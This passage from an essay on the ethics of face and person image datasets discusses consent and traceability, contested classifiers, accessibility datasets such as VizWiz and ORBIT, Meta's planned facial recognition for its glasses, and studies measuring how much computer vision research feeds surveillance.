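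### Why people cannot trace their own images

Almost none of the people whose photos MegaFace used as distractors could have known about it. *From Human to Data to Dataset* (Scheuerman, Weathington and colleagues, 2023) examined how hard it would be for such people to find out, using the documentation of 125 datasets built from websites, public places, public records or earlier datasets. Ordinary people appeared in 101 of them. Only two sets of creators mentioned consent, and one had asked the copyright holders, who may not be the people in the pictures. Three offered a way to have images removed.

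The sample is not fully representative, because Scheuerman and colleagues combined 88 randomly chosen datasets with others that were famous, controversial or familiar from earlier work. Some creators may also have obtained consent without recording it, but poor record keeping is unlikely to explain why 123 of the 125 datasets do not mention consent.

Photographs in these datasets are hard to trace for several reasons. The creators of 20 datasets gave no source more specific than the internet. Anyone could download 75 of the datasets without filling in a form, so there was no list of recipients. Creators had taken images for 22 of the datasets from earlier ones, and a Flickr picture could pass from Yahoo's collection into MegaFace and then into DiveFace. Once a developer has trained a model on the picture, users of the finished product cannot tell whose faces were used.

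Scheuerman and colleagues distinguish awareness (knowing that one's image is in use) from control (being able to do something about it). A person can gain awareness without control because the photographer usually owns the copyright, deleting an image from one dataset leaves copies elsewhere, and fully removing its influence from a model may require retraining the model from scratch.

It is hard for people to find out that they are in a dataset. Exposing.ai has a tool that searches datasets for Flickr usernames, which helps photographers more than the people they photographed. UCCS labels students with numbers instead of names, so the practical way for a student to find her pictures would be to run face recognition on everyone in the collection. Institutions have lost track of their images too. Harvey and LaPlace's *Munich Security Conference* reports at least 8,428 photographs from embassies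 in three face datasets, 5,667 of them in MegaFace.

The lack of records also makes it hard to establish what harm a dataset has done. Scheuerman and colleagues write that surveillance programmes directed at Uyghurs used both MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC. Harvey and LaPlace's evidence supports the narrower claim that companies supplying such surveillance used the datasets in published research.

### Purposes that critics reject outright

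The researchers behind all five datasets could have avoided some of the criticism by collecting their data better. Duke's researchers, for example, could have filmed volunteers indoors. Critics of other projects objected to the task itself.

In 2018 Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski of Stanford University published *Deep neural networks are more accurate than humans at detecting sexual orientation*. They took photographs of faces from a dating website and labelled each one gay or heterosexual according to the sex of the partners the user was looking for. Given one picture of a gay man and one of a heterosexual man, their program correctly identified the gay man 81% of the time. For women the figure was 71%. *An Ethical Highlighter* draws on this study for its example of a purpose that critics may call wrong in itself.

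Wang and Kosinski presented their work as a warning, arguing that companies and governments were already using software to infer intimate traits and that their own study only combined existing tools. This defence has some merit, because people cannot guard against a threat they believe to be impossible. But the classifier does the same thing whatever the motive for the study, and a hostile government could read the paper as proof that such inference is worth attempting and as a guide to doing it.

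Blaise Agüera y Arcas, Margaret Mitchell and Alexander Todorov objected on other grounds, arguing that the program may have relied on make-up, glasses and camera angles in the dating photographs rather than the shape of faces. If so, it would probably work less well on passport pictures, but that would not make it safe. Wang and Kosinski gave an example of 1,000 men, 70 of them gay, with five pictures of each. Of the 100 men the program rated most likely to be gay, 47 were. In a country that punishes homosexuality, the 53 who were not gay would be in danger too.

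Consent does not settle such disputes either. *Facial Feature Discovery for Ethnicity Recognition* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) describes software trained to distinguish Uyghur, Tibetan and Korean faces. The people photographed had consented, yet in 2019 four researchers asked the publisher, Wiley, to retract the paper. The volunteers could consent only for themselves, not for the other Uyghurs whom the police might pick out with the finished software and who were most at risk.

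Ethnicity labels have legitimate uses. Racial Faces in the Wild, a dataset of images from MS-Celeb-1M, sorts faces into four racial groups so that researchers can measure whether recognition works equally well for each. This requires labels on a fixed set of test images, not software that detects a persecuted minority among strangers. While Chinese police were using face recognition to track Uyghurs, the most obvious application of such software was also the most harmful. A defender could reply that the paper describes a technique and not its application, but it would take a substantial benefit to outweigh that harm.

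### Who is harmed in recent cases

Police can target a group without a classifier for sexual orientation or ethnicity. In March 2025 Hungary's parliament passed a law that banned Pride marches and allowed police to identify participants by face recognition. Ordinary face identification is enough because the march brings together the people the authorities want to find. After the Budapest march that June, police said they would not take action against attendees. The threat could still have kept others at home, and a more accurate system would have made it more credible.

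Other recent harms come from errors. New York police arrested Trevis Williams in April 2025 after face recognition software flagged him as a possible match for a man on security video. The New York Times reported that the victim had described someone about eight inches shorter and 70 pounds lighter. Williams spent more than two days in jail, and prosecutors later dropped the case. The arrests in Jacksonville that McConvey described in 2026 also happened because officers trusted a possible match.

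In 2025, US immigration officers began using a phone app called Mobile Fortify to identify people in the street by their faces. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, said that officials had described a match as definitive, even when a birth certificate contradicted it. A citizen whom the app misidentified could therefore be detained despite carrying proof of citizenship. There is no public evidence that any of the five datasets contributed to Mobile Fortify or to the systems in Hungary, New York or Florida.

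## Datasets and systems made for accessibility

Researchers also collect images to help blind people read a label, find their keys or learn what is in front of them. None of these tasks requires software to search for a particular person, so the purpose rules out some of the worst harms of surveillance datasets. The remaining harms fall on different people. The blind person taking the photo is often the most exposed, because they cannot check by eye what else the camera has captured. Relatives and passers-by may also appear in the background. Users may also be harmed if they trust a wrong answer, for example by taking the wrong pill.

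### Photographs taken to get an answer

VizWiz began as a phone app, released in May 2011. A blind user took a picture, recorded a spoken question such as "What type of soup is this?", and received an answer from paid workers or online contacts. *VizWiz Grand Challenge* (Gurari, Li and colleagues, 2018) reports that 11,045 people used the app to ask 72,205 questions over four years. The researchers wanted to help others develop software to answer such questions faster, more cheaply and more privately than human helpers could. They started with the 48,169 questions that users had agreed to share anonymously.

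Because people had taken these pictures to get help and not for research, the researchers had to remove personal information from the dataset. Crowd workers typed out the questions so that the dataset would contain no voices, and the researchers re-saved every image to remove hidden details such as location. Crowd workers then flagged 4,626 questions whose pictures showed part of a face, a name, an address, a bank card or anything else that might identify the photographer. Two members of the team removed another 2,693. In nearly half of those cases, they found nothing definite but suspected that a cluttered or blurred picture might reveal something identifying.

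Gurari and colleagues state that they filtered out about 31% of the candidates. Half of the removals (7,477) lacked a usable question, so the 31% figure overstates the privacy problem. Privacy, safety and decency account for the removal of about 15% of the candidates. The researchers had good reason to be cautious. Some libraries keep lists of their blind members, so even a menu from a local restaurant could help someone work out who took a photograph. But the filtering also reduced privacy in one way, because it showed the unfiltered pictures to more strangers.

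Many of the rejected pictures later became a separate dataset, *VizWiz-Priv*. Gurari, Li and colleagues (2019) examined 13,626 images left out of the first dataset and found private content in 5,537 of them, or about 12% of all the images in the two collections. Faces were the most common private object, and private text appeared mostly on papers, screens and letters.

People photographed much of this private content on purpose. For 62% of the 1,403 private images that came with a question, the question was about the private content itself, such as the number on a new credit card. Software that tells users to retake any picture with private content would help someone who had accidentally captured a relative's reflection in a window, but it would hinder someone trying to read a prescription.

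The app's terms promised that personally identifying information would be removed before any release, so the team replaced each private region with computer-generated content. They made similar edits to images without private content, so that a program could not identify private images just by spotting the edits. They wanted to enable software that warns blind photographers about private content, but a thief could use the same kind of detector to find bank cards in stolen photographs. *BIV-Priv-Seg* (2024) describes a dataset of 1,028 images that show private types of objects, but the objects did not contain the photographers' own information.

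Removing faces protects bystanders but leaves developers with little material for answering questions about people. Xiang described this conflict between being seen and being mis-seen, and here it affects the people the dataset is meant to help. Gurari and colleagues suggest creating artificial examples to fill such gaps.

A model trained on VizWiz must also learn when not to answer. Crowd workers judged about 28% of the questions unanswerable, often because the picture was blurred or did not show the object. A sighted user would notice this at once, but a blind user might not and could act on the model's confident guess.

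Some of the dataset's history has been lost in later work. *Quality-agnostic Image Captioning to Safely Assist People with Vision Impairment* (2023) used a captioned version of VizWiz but could not establish whether the photographers had consented. That information was in earlier papers but did not accompany the images. The 2023 paper also attributes the pictures to 11 people instead of 11,045. The figure of 11 may come from an early trial of the app.

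### Filming mugs, keys and front doors

The Microsoft-funded ORBIT project avoided many of these problems by asking blind people to film specific objects. The project aimed to develop teachable object recognisers, programs that learn to recognise a user's own belongings from a few examples. *ORBIT* (Massiceti, Zintgraf and colleagues, 2021) describes 3,822 videos of 486 objects, filmed by 77 blind and low-vision people. White canes, keys and wallets were among the most common objects.

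*Disability-first Dataset Creation* (Theodorou, Massiceti and colleagues, 2021) describes how collectors filmed objects. They put one hand beside the object, held the phone close to it and slowly drew the phone back, so that the object was likely to be in the picture. The app recorded no sound or metadata. A researcher watched every video, and if it showed a person in the background or a name on a card, the server deleted it and the app asked the collector to film again. The collectors had agreed to a public release and could withdraw later by email, but the researchers could not recall copies already downloaded.

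This safeguard relies on a sighted person. *AccessShare* (2024) notes that blind people have difficulty inspecting their own images for unintended content. An ORBIT collector could consent to publication in general but had to trust a researcher about what each video showed.

ORBIT's documentation says the dataset contains no sensitive data. That is probably true of any single video, but the object labels include an insulin pen, a cannabis vape battery, several front doors and an Ottawa bus stop, and the files are grouped under a number for each collector. Someone who recognised a front door could identify its owner without seeing a face, then find out what else that person had filmed. The risk is small, and the project's own data protection assessment rated it as low.

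India, Grayson and colleagues (2026), in *The ORBIT India Dataset*, adapted the procedure for 12 blind and low-vision collectors in India. The researchers found personal information in 3.8% of 105,243 frames and masked it by hand. The share was 6.5% when the object was among other things and 2.75% when it was on its own, so filming an object by itself protects privacy as well as making training easier. India and colleagues contrast their overall figure with about 13% for VizWiz. The comparison is loose because VizWiz users often needed help with private documents and the Indian collectors had already refilmed some of the worst videos.

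ORBIT's licence lets anyone adapt the videos, even commercially, although a disability organisation could write a narrower licence. *Evaluating Multimodal Language Models as Visual Assistants for Visually Impaired Users* (2025) tests general-purpose AI models on 1,069 of the clips. The task is new but is also meant to serve visually impaired people.

Theodorou and colleagues use the term "disability-first" for work that serves disabled people before it is extended to everyone else. They hoped from the start that ORBIT would have wider uses. A company that trained a warehouse robot on ORBIT would be using the data for something other than accessibility, but the pictures would be of objects such as mugs. ORBIT is fairly safe to reuse mainly because of what its creators excluded, and much less because its purpose was benign.

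### Describing, recognising and naming people

Blind people also want to know about the people around them, but neither dataset was designed for this. Software could describe a face, recognise a contact the user has enrolled, or name a stranger. These functions can feel similar to the user, but they need different data.

| Function | Example | Training data | Data needed during use |
|---|---|---|---|
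| Describing a face | "A woman with short grey hair, smiling" | Photographs with captions or attribute labels | Only the current picture |
| Recognising an enrolled contact | "Anna is by the door" | Several photographs each of many people, labelled by identity | A few photographs of Anna, and her name |
| Naming a stranger | The full name of a woman on a train | The same as for an enrolled contact | Named photographs of a large part of the population |

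Software that attaches a name to a face is performing face identification, even if it names only the user's friends and they are happy to be recognised. A company that has built this function can use the same model to name strangers. It only has to replace the user's short list of friends with a longer list of people who may never have met the user.

Enrolling a friend works much like teaching a recogniser about a mug. In the ORBIT benchmark, the user teaches the program a set of objects *P*. For each new video frame *x*, the program gives every object *p* in the set a score *f*ₚ(*x*) and chooses the highest:

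answer = argmax over *p* in *P* of *f*ₚ(*x*)

This rule always returns something from the user's set. If *P* contained friends instead of objects, the program would give every stranger the name of the friend they most resembled. A face recogniser therefore needs a threshold, and should stay silent or say "someone you haven't enrolled" when the highest score falls below it. The device still has to scan strangers' faces to apply the threshold, even though it does not name them.

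A short list also reduces mistakes. In the earlier example, the blind user's device had 20 friends on its list and misnamed two of 2,000 strangers in a month, which is about one error in 20,000 comparisons. If the user added every online contact and the list grew to 1,000 people, each stranger would have a 4.9% chance of matching someone on it, by the formula used for the watchlist. The device would then misname about 98 strangers a month, more than the 90 meetings with friends that it correctly announced.

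### Meta's Name Tag

Meta sells Ray-Ban glasses with a camera and an AI assistant. In May 2025, *How We're Advancing Accessibility at Meta* (Williams, 2025) announced that the glasses could give more detailed descriptions and that a service connecting blind users to sighted volunteers would expand to 18 countries. Neither feature requires facial recognition.

An internal memo from the same month discussed a feature that does. Known as Name Tag, it would let wearers identify people and get information about them from the assistant. The New York Times reported on the memo in February 2026, and MacRumors' *Meta Plans 'Name Tag' Facial Recognition for Ray-Ban Smart Glasses* summarises the report. Meta planned to offer the feature first to people attending a conference for the blind and then to the general public, but the conference release did not happen. The memo also proposed launching when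 critical civil society groups would "have their resources focused on other concerns".

Meta was considering whether Name Tag should recognise only people the wearer already knew through a Meta platform, or also strangers with public accounts on sites such as Instagram. According to the report, Name Tag would not let wearers look up just anyone. Meta replied that it was "still thinking through options" and would take a thoughtful approach if it released anything.

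The memo is strong evidence that Meta expected opposition and hoped to avoid some of it. The evidence about the conference is more ambiguous. A company might begin with blind users because they would benefit most, because critics would find it awkward to object, or for both reasons.

On 4 June 2026, Wired reported that it had found face recognition code in the app for Meta's smart glasses. *Move Fast, Surveil Things* (Quintin, 2026) reports that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) confirmed this by examining the app's code. According to *Meta's smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize* (Horne, 2026), the feature did not appear to be switched on, but Meta had added its main components as early as January. The Next Web reported that the app was on more than 50 million phones. It also reported that the code turned faces into biometric signatures, which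 are numerical descriptions used for matching, and stored unrecognised faces on the user's phone.

A device can tell a blind user which friends are in the room without keeping strangers' faces. Meta may have had an innocent reason, such as letting the wearer add a name after an introduction. Even so, the phone would build up a collection of faces from people who had not agreed to it.

Meta removed almost all of the code in an update on 5 June. It denied that the timing was related to Wired's article and said it had made no decision about the feature. EFF notes that Meta would not tell Wired whether Name Tag might return, or what had happened to any data from internal tests. In July, Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, confirmed in an interview that the company was still exploring face identification for the glasses.

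### Accessibility as a justification

Bosworth bases his case on requests from blind people. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta CTO confirms facial recognition in AI glasses*, quotes him as saying that their most common request is "who's in the room with me?" He added that they want this information about people they already know and are not asking for a central database of faces. A group for veterans with brain injuries had made a similar request because its members struggled to remember whom they were talking to.

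Bosworth has an interest in the product and gave no figures, but the need he described is easy to understand. A sighted person who enters a room sees at once which colleagues are there. A blind person often has to ask who is present or wait for others to speak. With an app such as Be My Eyes, a sighted volunteer can look through the user's phone camera and say that two people are standing by the window, but won't know that one of them is the user's sister. A device that recognised her could tell the user she was there.

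Other testimony supports the glasses more than it supports face recognition. In CBS News' *Meta's AI glasses could mean more independence for the blind community*, the legally blind athlete Emeline Lakrout says the glasses make daily tasks quicker and leave her less tired. Meta's *Our AI Wearables Are “Changing the Game” for Disabled People* (2026) quotes Donald Overton, a blind army veteran who uses them to read restaurant menus. The glasses already provide these substantial benefits without naming anybody.

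*For Meta's Smart Glasses, Access Is An Afterthought* (Aboulafia, 2026) argues that Meta was using disability rights as a "Trojan horse" for a much broader product. Aboulafia, who works on disability rights at the Center for Democracy & Technology, accepts that some blind people find the glasses useful and that some rely on other apps that recognise faces or read expressions. She objects that a feature that might identify anyone with a public Instagram account goes beyond that need. She also quotes the American Foundation for the Blind, which called the glasses "an accessibility tool only by coincidence".

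Sales figures support her view that accessibility was not the main market. Meta's glasses sold about seven million units in 2025, and most buyers were presumably sighted. Aboulafia also points out that blind people can be bystanders. A small light shows when the glasses are recording, but a blind passer-by cannot see it, and disabled people are more likely than others to suffer stalking and violence from partners. A feature that Meta presents as an aid for disabled people could therefore put them in greater danger.

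EFF distrusts any limit that depends on Meta's goodwill. It says Meta gave up an earlier face recognition system, which suggested tags for people in Facebook photos, only after facing legal and financial consequences, and it wants privacy laws that let individuals sue. Meta said it closed the system because it needed to find the right balance. Whichever account is correct, Meta has reversed its policy once and could do so again, and it could widen the list of recognisable people with a software update.

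Even if Name Tag were kept off the market, people could still identify strangers. In 2024 two Harvard students combined Meta's glasses with PimEyes, a face search engine, and identified people on the Boston subway. But their method took some effort, whereas a built-in feature would make the same ability available to millions of people. Their experiment is a reason to restrict face search engines too, and does little to justify adding one to the glasses.

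Aboulafia's argument is convincing against the version that covers public accounts. It is weaker against one that recognises only a user's friends, which would match the request Bosworth described. A version based on Meta connections would fall between the two, because people often accept online contacts they barely know and may still be connected to an abusive former partner.

### Limits that could satisfy both sides

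The glasses could meet the need Bosworth described and answer most of the critics' objections, mainly by limiting who is on the reference list. Anna would have to agree before the user could enrol her, perhaps by confirming on her own phone, and could remove herself at any time. The user's device would do the matching, immediately delete the signature of every unrecognised face, and send nothing to Meta. The glasses would describe everyone else without naming them.

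Reserving the feature for blind people would force them to prove their disability to a technology company. Requiring consent from the people enrolled would make that restriction unnecessary, but it would also make the feature less convenient. A blind teacher might have to ask 30 pupils and their parents, and some colleagues would refuse. People with memory problems might need help to enrol anyone.

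The design would also need to guard against mistakes and later changes. The glasses could say "possibly Anna" when a match was uncertain, and limiting the list to a few people would reduce false matches. Outside experts could check that the software deleted strangers' faces, and the kind of law EFF wants would give people a remedy if Meta quietly extended the list. The recording signal would also have to reach blind bystanders. A sound would work but would draw attention to the wearer. A wireless signal that a bystander's phone could announce would be more discreet.

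These limits would not satisfy someone who objects to any scanning of passers-by, since the glasses would still have to analyse each face before discarding it. Friends who carry phones could be identified without a camera. They could allow their phones to send a short-range signal that only the blind user's device could recognise, and the device would announce, for example, that Anna was nearby. It could not identify which of several people was Anna, and it would fail if she had left her phone at home, but it would tell the user which friends were in the room without capturing anyone's face.

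## How much computer vision research ends in surveillance

The same computer vision model could tell a blind user that a friend has arrived or alert police to the arrival of a protester. Datasets and methods that can serve both beneficial and harmful ends are called dual-use. Examples are easy to find, and two teams have tried to measure how common dual use is across computer vision. Their results look incompatible. One found that 90% of a sample of papers extracted data about people, while the other found that about 5.5% of papers dealt with surveillance tasks. Neither figure is the share of research that ends up in working surveillance systems, which is much harder to measure.

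### Papers and the patents that cite them

In *The Surveillance AI Pipeline*, Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues (2023) used patents to trace how research is applied outside universities. They collected more than 19,000 papers from 1990 to 2020 from CVPR, the most influential computer vision conference, and more than 23,000 patents that cite them. *Nature* published the study in 2025.

Six researchers read 100 of the papers, all from 2010 or later, and 100 patents that cited them. For each document, they recorded the most specific kind of data about people that the technology extracts.

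| Kind of data | Papers | Patents | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body parts | 35% | 27% | Recognising faces, following eye movements |
| Whole bodies | 36% | 38% | Tracking or counting people as they walk or shop |
| Human spaces | 18% | 16% | Identifying things in a home, office or street |
| Other traces of people | 1% | 5% | Finding an item of clothing from a sketch |
| Unspecified | 9% | 13% | "Images" or "objects" in general |
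| Non-human data only | 1% | 1% | Material unconnected with people |

The first four rows add up to the study's best-known result, that 90% of the papers and 86% of the patents extract data about people. ScienceBlog's *Computer Vision Research Fuels Mass Surveillance Machine* wrongly gives the 90% as the share of papers that extract data about human bodies, but bodies and body parts together account for 71%.

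Kalluri and colleagues had too many patents to read, about 23,000, so they searched them for 57 words they associated with surveillance. They called any patent containing at least one of these words a surveillance patent. Of the 664 CVPR papers from the 1990s that were cited by patents, half were cited by at least one surveillance patent. For the 2010s, the share was 79% of 2,327 papers. The number of papers cited by surveillance patents therefore rose from roughly 330 to 1,840, the fivefold rise mentioned in news reports. Each decade covers eight years of the conference, because they left out papers too recent for many patents to have cited them.

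Most of the rise comes from growth in the number of papers cited by patents, which went up 3.5 times, while the surveillance share went up only about 1.6 times. A larger conference and more patenting could therefore explain much of the increase. But the field's interests also changed. Words such as "shape" and "edge" were typical of paper titles in the 1990s, and "action" and "person" in the 2010s, a comparison that does not depend on the patents.

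Links to surveillance patents are common across institutions. Among those with at least ten papers cited in patents, 74% had most of those papers cited in surveillance patents. Trinity College Dublin, where one of the researchers works, names Microsoft, Carnegie Mellon University and MIT as the largest sources of such papers.

### People as "objects"

Kalluri and colleagues argue that the field's vocabulary hides how much of its work concerns people. One paper in the sample defines "objects" to include human body parts as well as things. The text of another is about classifying objects and never mentions people, but its first figure includes, in tiny print, the labels "person" and "person sitting".

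In 404 Media's *How the "Surveillance AI Pipeline" Literally Objectifies Human Beings*, Myra Cheng, one of the researchers, said that calling people "objects" is dehumanising and makes it easier to separate a method from its consequences. The word also has an innocent explanation, since the same program can draw boxes around pedestrians and bicycles. The Duke professor who said he studied the motion of "people, cars, fish or other" was describing his algorithms correctly. The word is therefore poor evidence that anyone meant to conceal surveillance. But someone who writes "object" throughout a paper is less likely to ask whether the method should be used on people. Anyone who counts papers by their titles and abstracts will also miss some that concern people.

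### What the patent study can support

Kalluri and colleagues define surveillance as gathering or attending to data that can be connected to other people. Scholars of surveillance recognise this definition, but it is much broader than the everyday meaning. It covers a car that brakes for a pedestrian, and a phone maker's patent for face unlocking falls under "body parts". Luca Soldaini, another of the researchers, defended including cars by pointing out that police have requested footage from self-driving vehicles. That is a good reason to worry about cars that store video, but a weaker reason to count pedestrian detection itself as surveillance, since a car can brake without keeping the picture.

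The team also looked for technologies that keep all data under the control of the person it describes, and found none in the 200 documents. However, papers rarely mention data storage, so many of the researchers may not have considered it.

The sample of 100 papers gives the 90% figure a margin of error of about six percentage points either way. A more serious limitation is that the team sampled only papers that patents had cited, which leaves out research with no apparent commercial value. The 90% therefore describes patent-cited papers from one conference, not computer vision as a whole. Scimex goes further in the headline of *Big Brother IS watching you!*, claiming that most research in the field "is for spying on people".

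The keyword search is the weakest part of the study. The list includes "surveillance" and "prisoner", but also "face", "hand", "man", "office" and "street". A patent for a fruit-sorting robot could qualify because it contains the phrase "on the other hand". The team checked ten patents for each word and dropped unreliable words such as "store", which usually referred to computer memory, but small errors still add up over 57 words and several patents. If 40% of patents unrelated to surveillance contained one of the words by chance, a paper cited in three such patents would have a 78% chance (1 − 0.6³) of being linked to surveillance. The 40% is a made-up figure to illustrate how a high share could arise without much surveillance.

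Kalluri and colleagues call their keyword counts a lower bound, because for some patents they could search only the abstract. Their data also missed about a fifth of the citations between patents and papers. Both gaps would make the counts too low, while accidental keyword matches would make them too high, so the total could be wrong in either direction.

A patent also doesn't show that a technology was deployed. Companies patent many things they never build, and they list many possible uses to broaden a patent. One patent in the sample mentions patrolling the US borders with Canada and Mexico, but this does not show that any border agency bought the invention. However, police can also use unpatented software. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Wake up call for AI* (2025) carefully states that most of the patents "can be used" in surveillance technologies.

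### A narrower count

Acharya, Langenkamp and Dunham (2022), in *Trends in AI Research for the Visual Surveillance of Populations*, started from specific tasks. They worked at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, and chose six tasks with clear uses in watching people:

- face recognition
- person re-identification
- action recognition, such as noticing that someone is running
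- emotion recognition
- crowd counting
- facial spoofing detection, which catches people who try to fool a face recognition system

They then trained a language model to find tasks in the titles and abstracts of English-language papers. Of roughly 260,000 computer vision papers published between 2015 and 2019, about 14,000 (5.5%) mentioned at least one of the six tasks. The share would still have been below 7% if general terms such as "video surveillance" and "public safety" had been included.

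The share stayed fairly stable over the five years, which is consistent with the rise that Kalluri and colleagues found between the 1990s and the 2010s. In 2019 the share was 4% in the United States and the European Union, 6% in China, and between 7% and 8% in India, Southeast Asia and the Middle East. China still produced 42% of the surveillance papers that year, mainly because it produced so much computer vision research overall. Person re-identification, the task for which Duke's researchers filmed their campus, grew from 150 papers in 2015 to almost 600 in 2019.

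Most of the gap between 5.5% and 90% comes from what each team counted. The table applies their rules to some typical papers.

| Subject of the paper | Data about people (Kalluri and colleagues) | Surveillance task (Acharya and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Following a person between cameras | Yes | Yes |
| Recognising players' gestures in a video game | Yes | No |
| Identifying furniture in an office | Yes | No |
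| Removing noise from blurry photographs | Only if people or their surroundings feature in it | No |

The teams also analyzed different papers, and different parts of them. Acharya and colleagues included papers that no company ever cited, and their software could not detect pedestrians in a figure if the abstract mentioned only "objects".

The CSET figure is the better guide to how much research addresses tasks with an obvious surveillance use, but it leaves out research that helps surveillance indirectly. Such research may come from laboratories that have never worked on surveillance. General-purpose tasks such as object detection appeared in about half of the vision papers from 2019. Acharya and colleagues point out that the most cited re-identification paper of that year attributed most of the recent progress to better general methods for training neural networks rather than to methods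 designed for re-identification.

Counting by task can also include too much. *ReGraph* (2026) is a study of how the brain might learn relationships between things. Its model learns to recognise what a hand is doing to an object, so the paper would count as action recognition and hence as surveillance research. The researchers accept that others could use the method to monitor workers, but they did not develop it for that purpose.

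Changes in wording make trends hard to follow. *The Securitization of Science* (2026), a preliminary analysis of computer science titles and abstracts, reports that the term "facial recognition" was 53% less frequent in 2019–2023 than in 2014–2017, while "surveillance" was 17% more frequent. In papers with a Chinese affiliation, "facial recognition" disappeared. Chinese researchers are unlikely to have abandoned the subject, and some may have used other terms for it. Acharya and colleagues needed 39 search terms to capture their six tasks.

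Neither team's collection includes papers published after 2020, so both miss most of the research on vision-language models, which answer questions about images in ordinary words. According to *VESSI* (2026), the use of these models to analyse surveillance video is growing quickly but is still limited in high-stakes work. Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union describes a test in which one security company's product gave some "incredibly impressive" results and some "incredibly bad" ones. A guard can ask such a product to find a man with a red backpack, even if it was trained on images from holiday albums. Privacy International's *Statement for Informal Exchanges on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns that all kinds of data are now used to train tools for military aims. As more surveillance tools are trained on data collected for other purposes, a count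 of surveillance papers becomes a less useful measure of surveillance.

### Is the user responsible, or the creator?

Even an exact figure would not settle what the creator of a dataset owes to the people it may harm. Some researchers hold that responsibility lies with the user, because the creator does not choose the targets of surveillance and usually never learns who carries it out. *That's important, but* (2023), a study of how computer scientists anticipate the consequences of their work, mentions contributors to open-source deepfake software who felt unable to control what others did with it. The uses are also very mixed. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) points out that face recognition is used for phone unlocking and border control as well as covert monitoring.

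Yu-Ting Kuo, who founded Microsoft's computer vision group, used to argue that technology is neutral and that only its users are good or bad. "That was my excuse," he says in *Why They're Worried* (2023). His team was excited when Microsoft released a face recognition system in 2015, and did not think of government agencies using it to harm citizens. He now regrets this. By then, the US government had been funding face recognition for police and security work for more than 20 years, so the team could have foreseen government use, though not necessarily every abuse.

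Blaming the user works best when someone can hold the user to account. It does little to protect people when the user is their own government. The creator can also be at fault, even when the user is guilty.

### Answering for foreseeable uses

Under a stricter view, creators are responsible for uses they could have foreseen. Kalluri and colleagues consider their evidence strong on this point because they coded what researchers and inventors had written about their own technology. People who describe a use in advance cannot later call it an unexpected abuse by "bad actors". This criticism is fair for some work, such as *Exploring Techniques for Vision Based Human Activity Recognition* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2013), which presents predicting crimes and alerting the police as benefits of the field. It is less fair to a researcher who wrote about identifying furniture in an office and may not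 have foreseen the monitoring of the people who work there.

The difficulty with this standard is that almost any use is foreseeable once dual use is common knowledge. Nature's 2020 editorial *Facial-recognition research needs an ethical reckoning* notes that many researchers already know their work allows people to be identified and targeted on an unprecedented scale. A workable rule must consider how likely and how serious a harm is, and how much the dataset adds to what a harmful user already has. A police force with thousands of cameras gains little from another few hours of street video, but a start-up that wants to sell tracking software to that force may gain a great deal if every person in the footage is already labelled.

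Some researchers now limit what they release. *ReGraph* published models trained on only 33 kinds of hand action, along with code for research use. *Instance-Level Composed Image Retrieval* (2025) introduced a dataset for finding a particular landmark or product in a large image collection. The dataset includes no human identifiers and is offered only for testing. The paper expects such searches to help blind people and museums, but warns that someone could also use them to trace a specific building or vehicle. These limits make misuse harder but don't prevent it. Anyone with suitable videos could retrain the *ReGraph* code, and a better method for finding a particular car also makes it easier to find the driver.

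### Deciding not to build

In *Beyond Fairness in Computer Vision* (2024), Timnit Gebru, who led the work on datasheets, and Remi Denton survey the harms of computer vision and conclude that many have no purely technical remedy. For example, making a system equally accurate for every group does not help a group that the system exists to control. They argue that researchers should also consider not building certain systems at all, and they discuss refusal alongside whistleblowing, collective action and funding that does not come from the military or multinational companies. Such funding would be a large change. In *The Weaponization of Computer Vision* (2026), Garcia and Katirai trace the field's continuing military and surveillance ties through its conference sponsors.

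Gebru and Denton want researchers to keep working on computer vision, but they favour small systems built for a specific task with the communities that will use them. Their examples include an app that helps farmers monitor the health of their plants and an analysis of satellite images that shows the effects of discriminatory policies, and neither requires a collection of faces.

Others had made similar arguments. *When Not to Design, Build, or Deploy* (Bryant, Hall and colleagues, 2020), presented at a conference session, discussed face and emotion recognition for monitoring schoolchildren as a case for holding back. Abeba Birhane, who co-wrote the patent study, has said that computer vision researchers could exercise a right to conscientious objection. This agreement is not entirely independent, because Gebru commented on an early version of the patent study.

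One objection to refusing such work is that someone else will build the system. Joseph Redmon, the creator of YOLO, a widely used program for detecting objects, gave up computer vision research in 2020 because of its military uses and its effects on privacy. Other developers kept improving YOLO, so his refusal did little to slow the technology. It did draw attention to the problem, and the organisers of the AI for Peace workshop invited both Redmon and Gebru to speak in April 2026. Refusal is likely to have more effect on datasets that are expensive to collect than on programs that any skilled team can rewrite.

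A stronger objection is that refusing to collect or share images of people also does harm. Engineers cannot teach a car to avoid pedestrians without pictures of pedestrians, including children and people in wheelchairs. A doctor measuring how patients walk after a stroke needs video of people walking, and the methods for analysing it may also help a camera follow a suspect. Outsiders checking a company's face recognition for racial bias need faces from different groups. Racial Faces in the Wild provides them, but it depends on MS-Celeb-1M, which many critics think Microsoft should never have released. If nobody shared such data, large companies and governments would still have their own, and others would find it harder to test their claims.

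These benefits are good reasons to collect images of people, but they rarely require making the images public. The doctor can ask patients for consent and share the video with other hospitals. An auditor needs a fixed set of test faces, which an independent laboratory could hold while companies submit their software for testing. Pedestrian data is harder to restrict because many firms need it in large quantities, but they do not need names or, for most purposes, the ability to recognise the same pedestrian the next day.

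## How datasets come to be used outside their purpose

Creators who publish images of people without restricting access lose much of their control over how the images are used. Others can copy the files, crop them for a new task, add labels, train models on them or advertise a model's score on the dataset's test. Any of these can lead to purpose creep, the gradual widening of a dataset's use beyond its original purpose.

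*Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021) is the main historical study of how datasets come to be used outside their purpose. From a list of 54 face and person recognition datasets, the researchers chose three: DukeMTMC and MS-Celeb-1M, the most cited of those that had been withdrawn, and LFW, which was old enough to show changes over time. They found 41 derivatives, which are datasets or models made from an earlier dataset. They then gathered more than 10,000 papers that cited one of the three datasets or a derivative, and one researcher read a sample of 946 to see which had actually used the data.

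Peng and colleagues describe their counts as lower bounds because they had no systematic way to find every derivative. Their study also misses users who never published, as do Harvey and LaPlace's searches. Only one person classified the papers, so it is unclear how often a second reader would have disagreed.

### Copies that outlast a withdrawal

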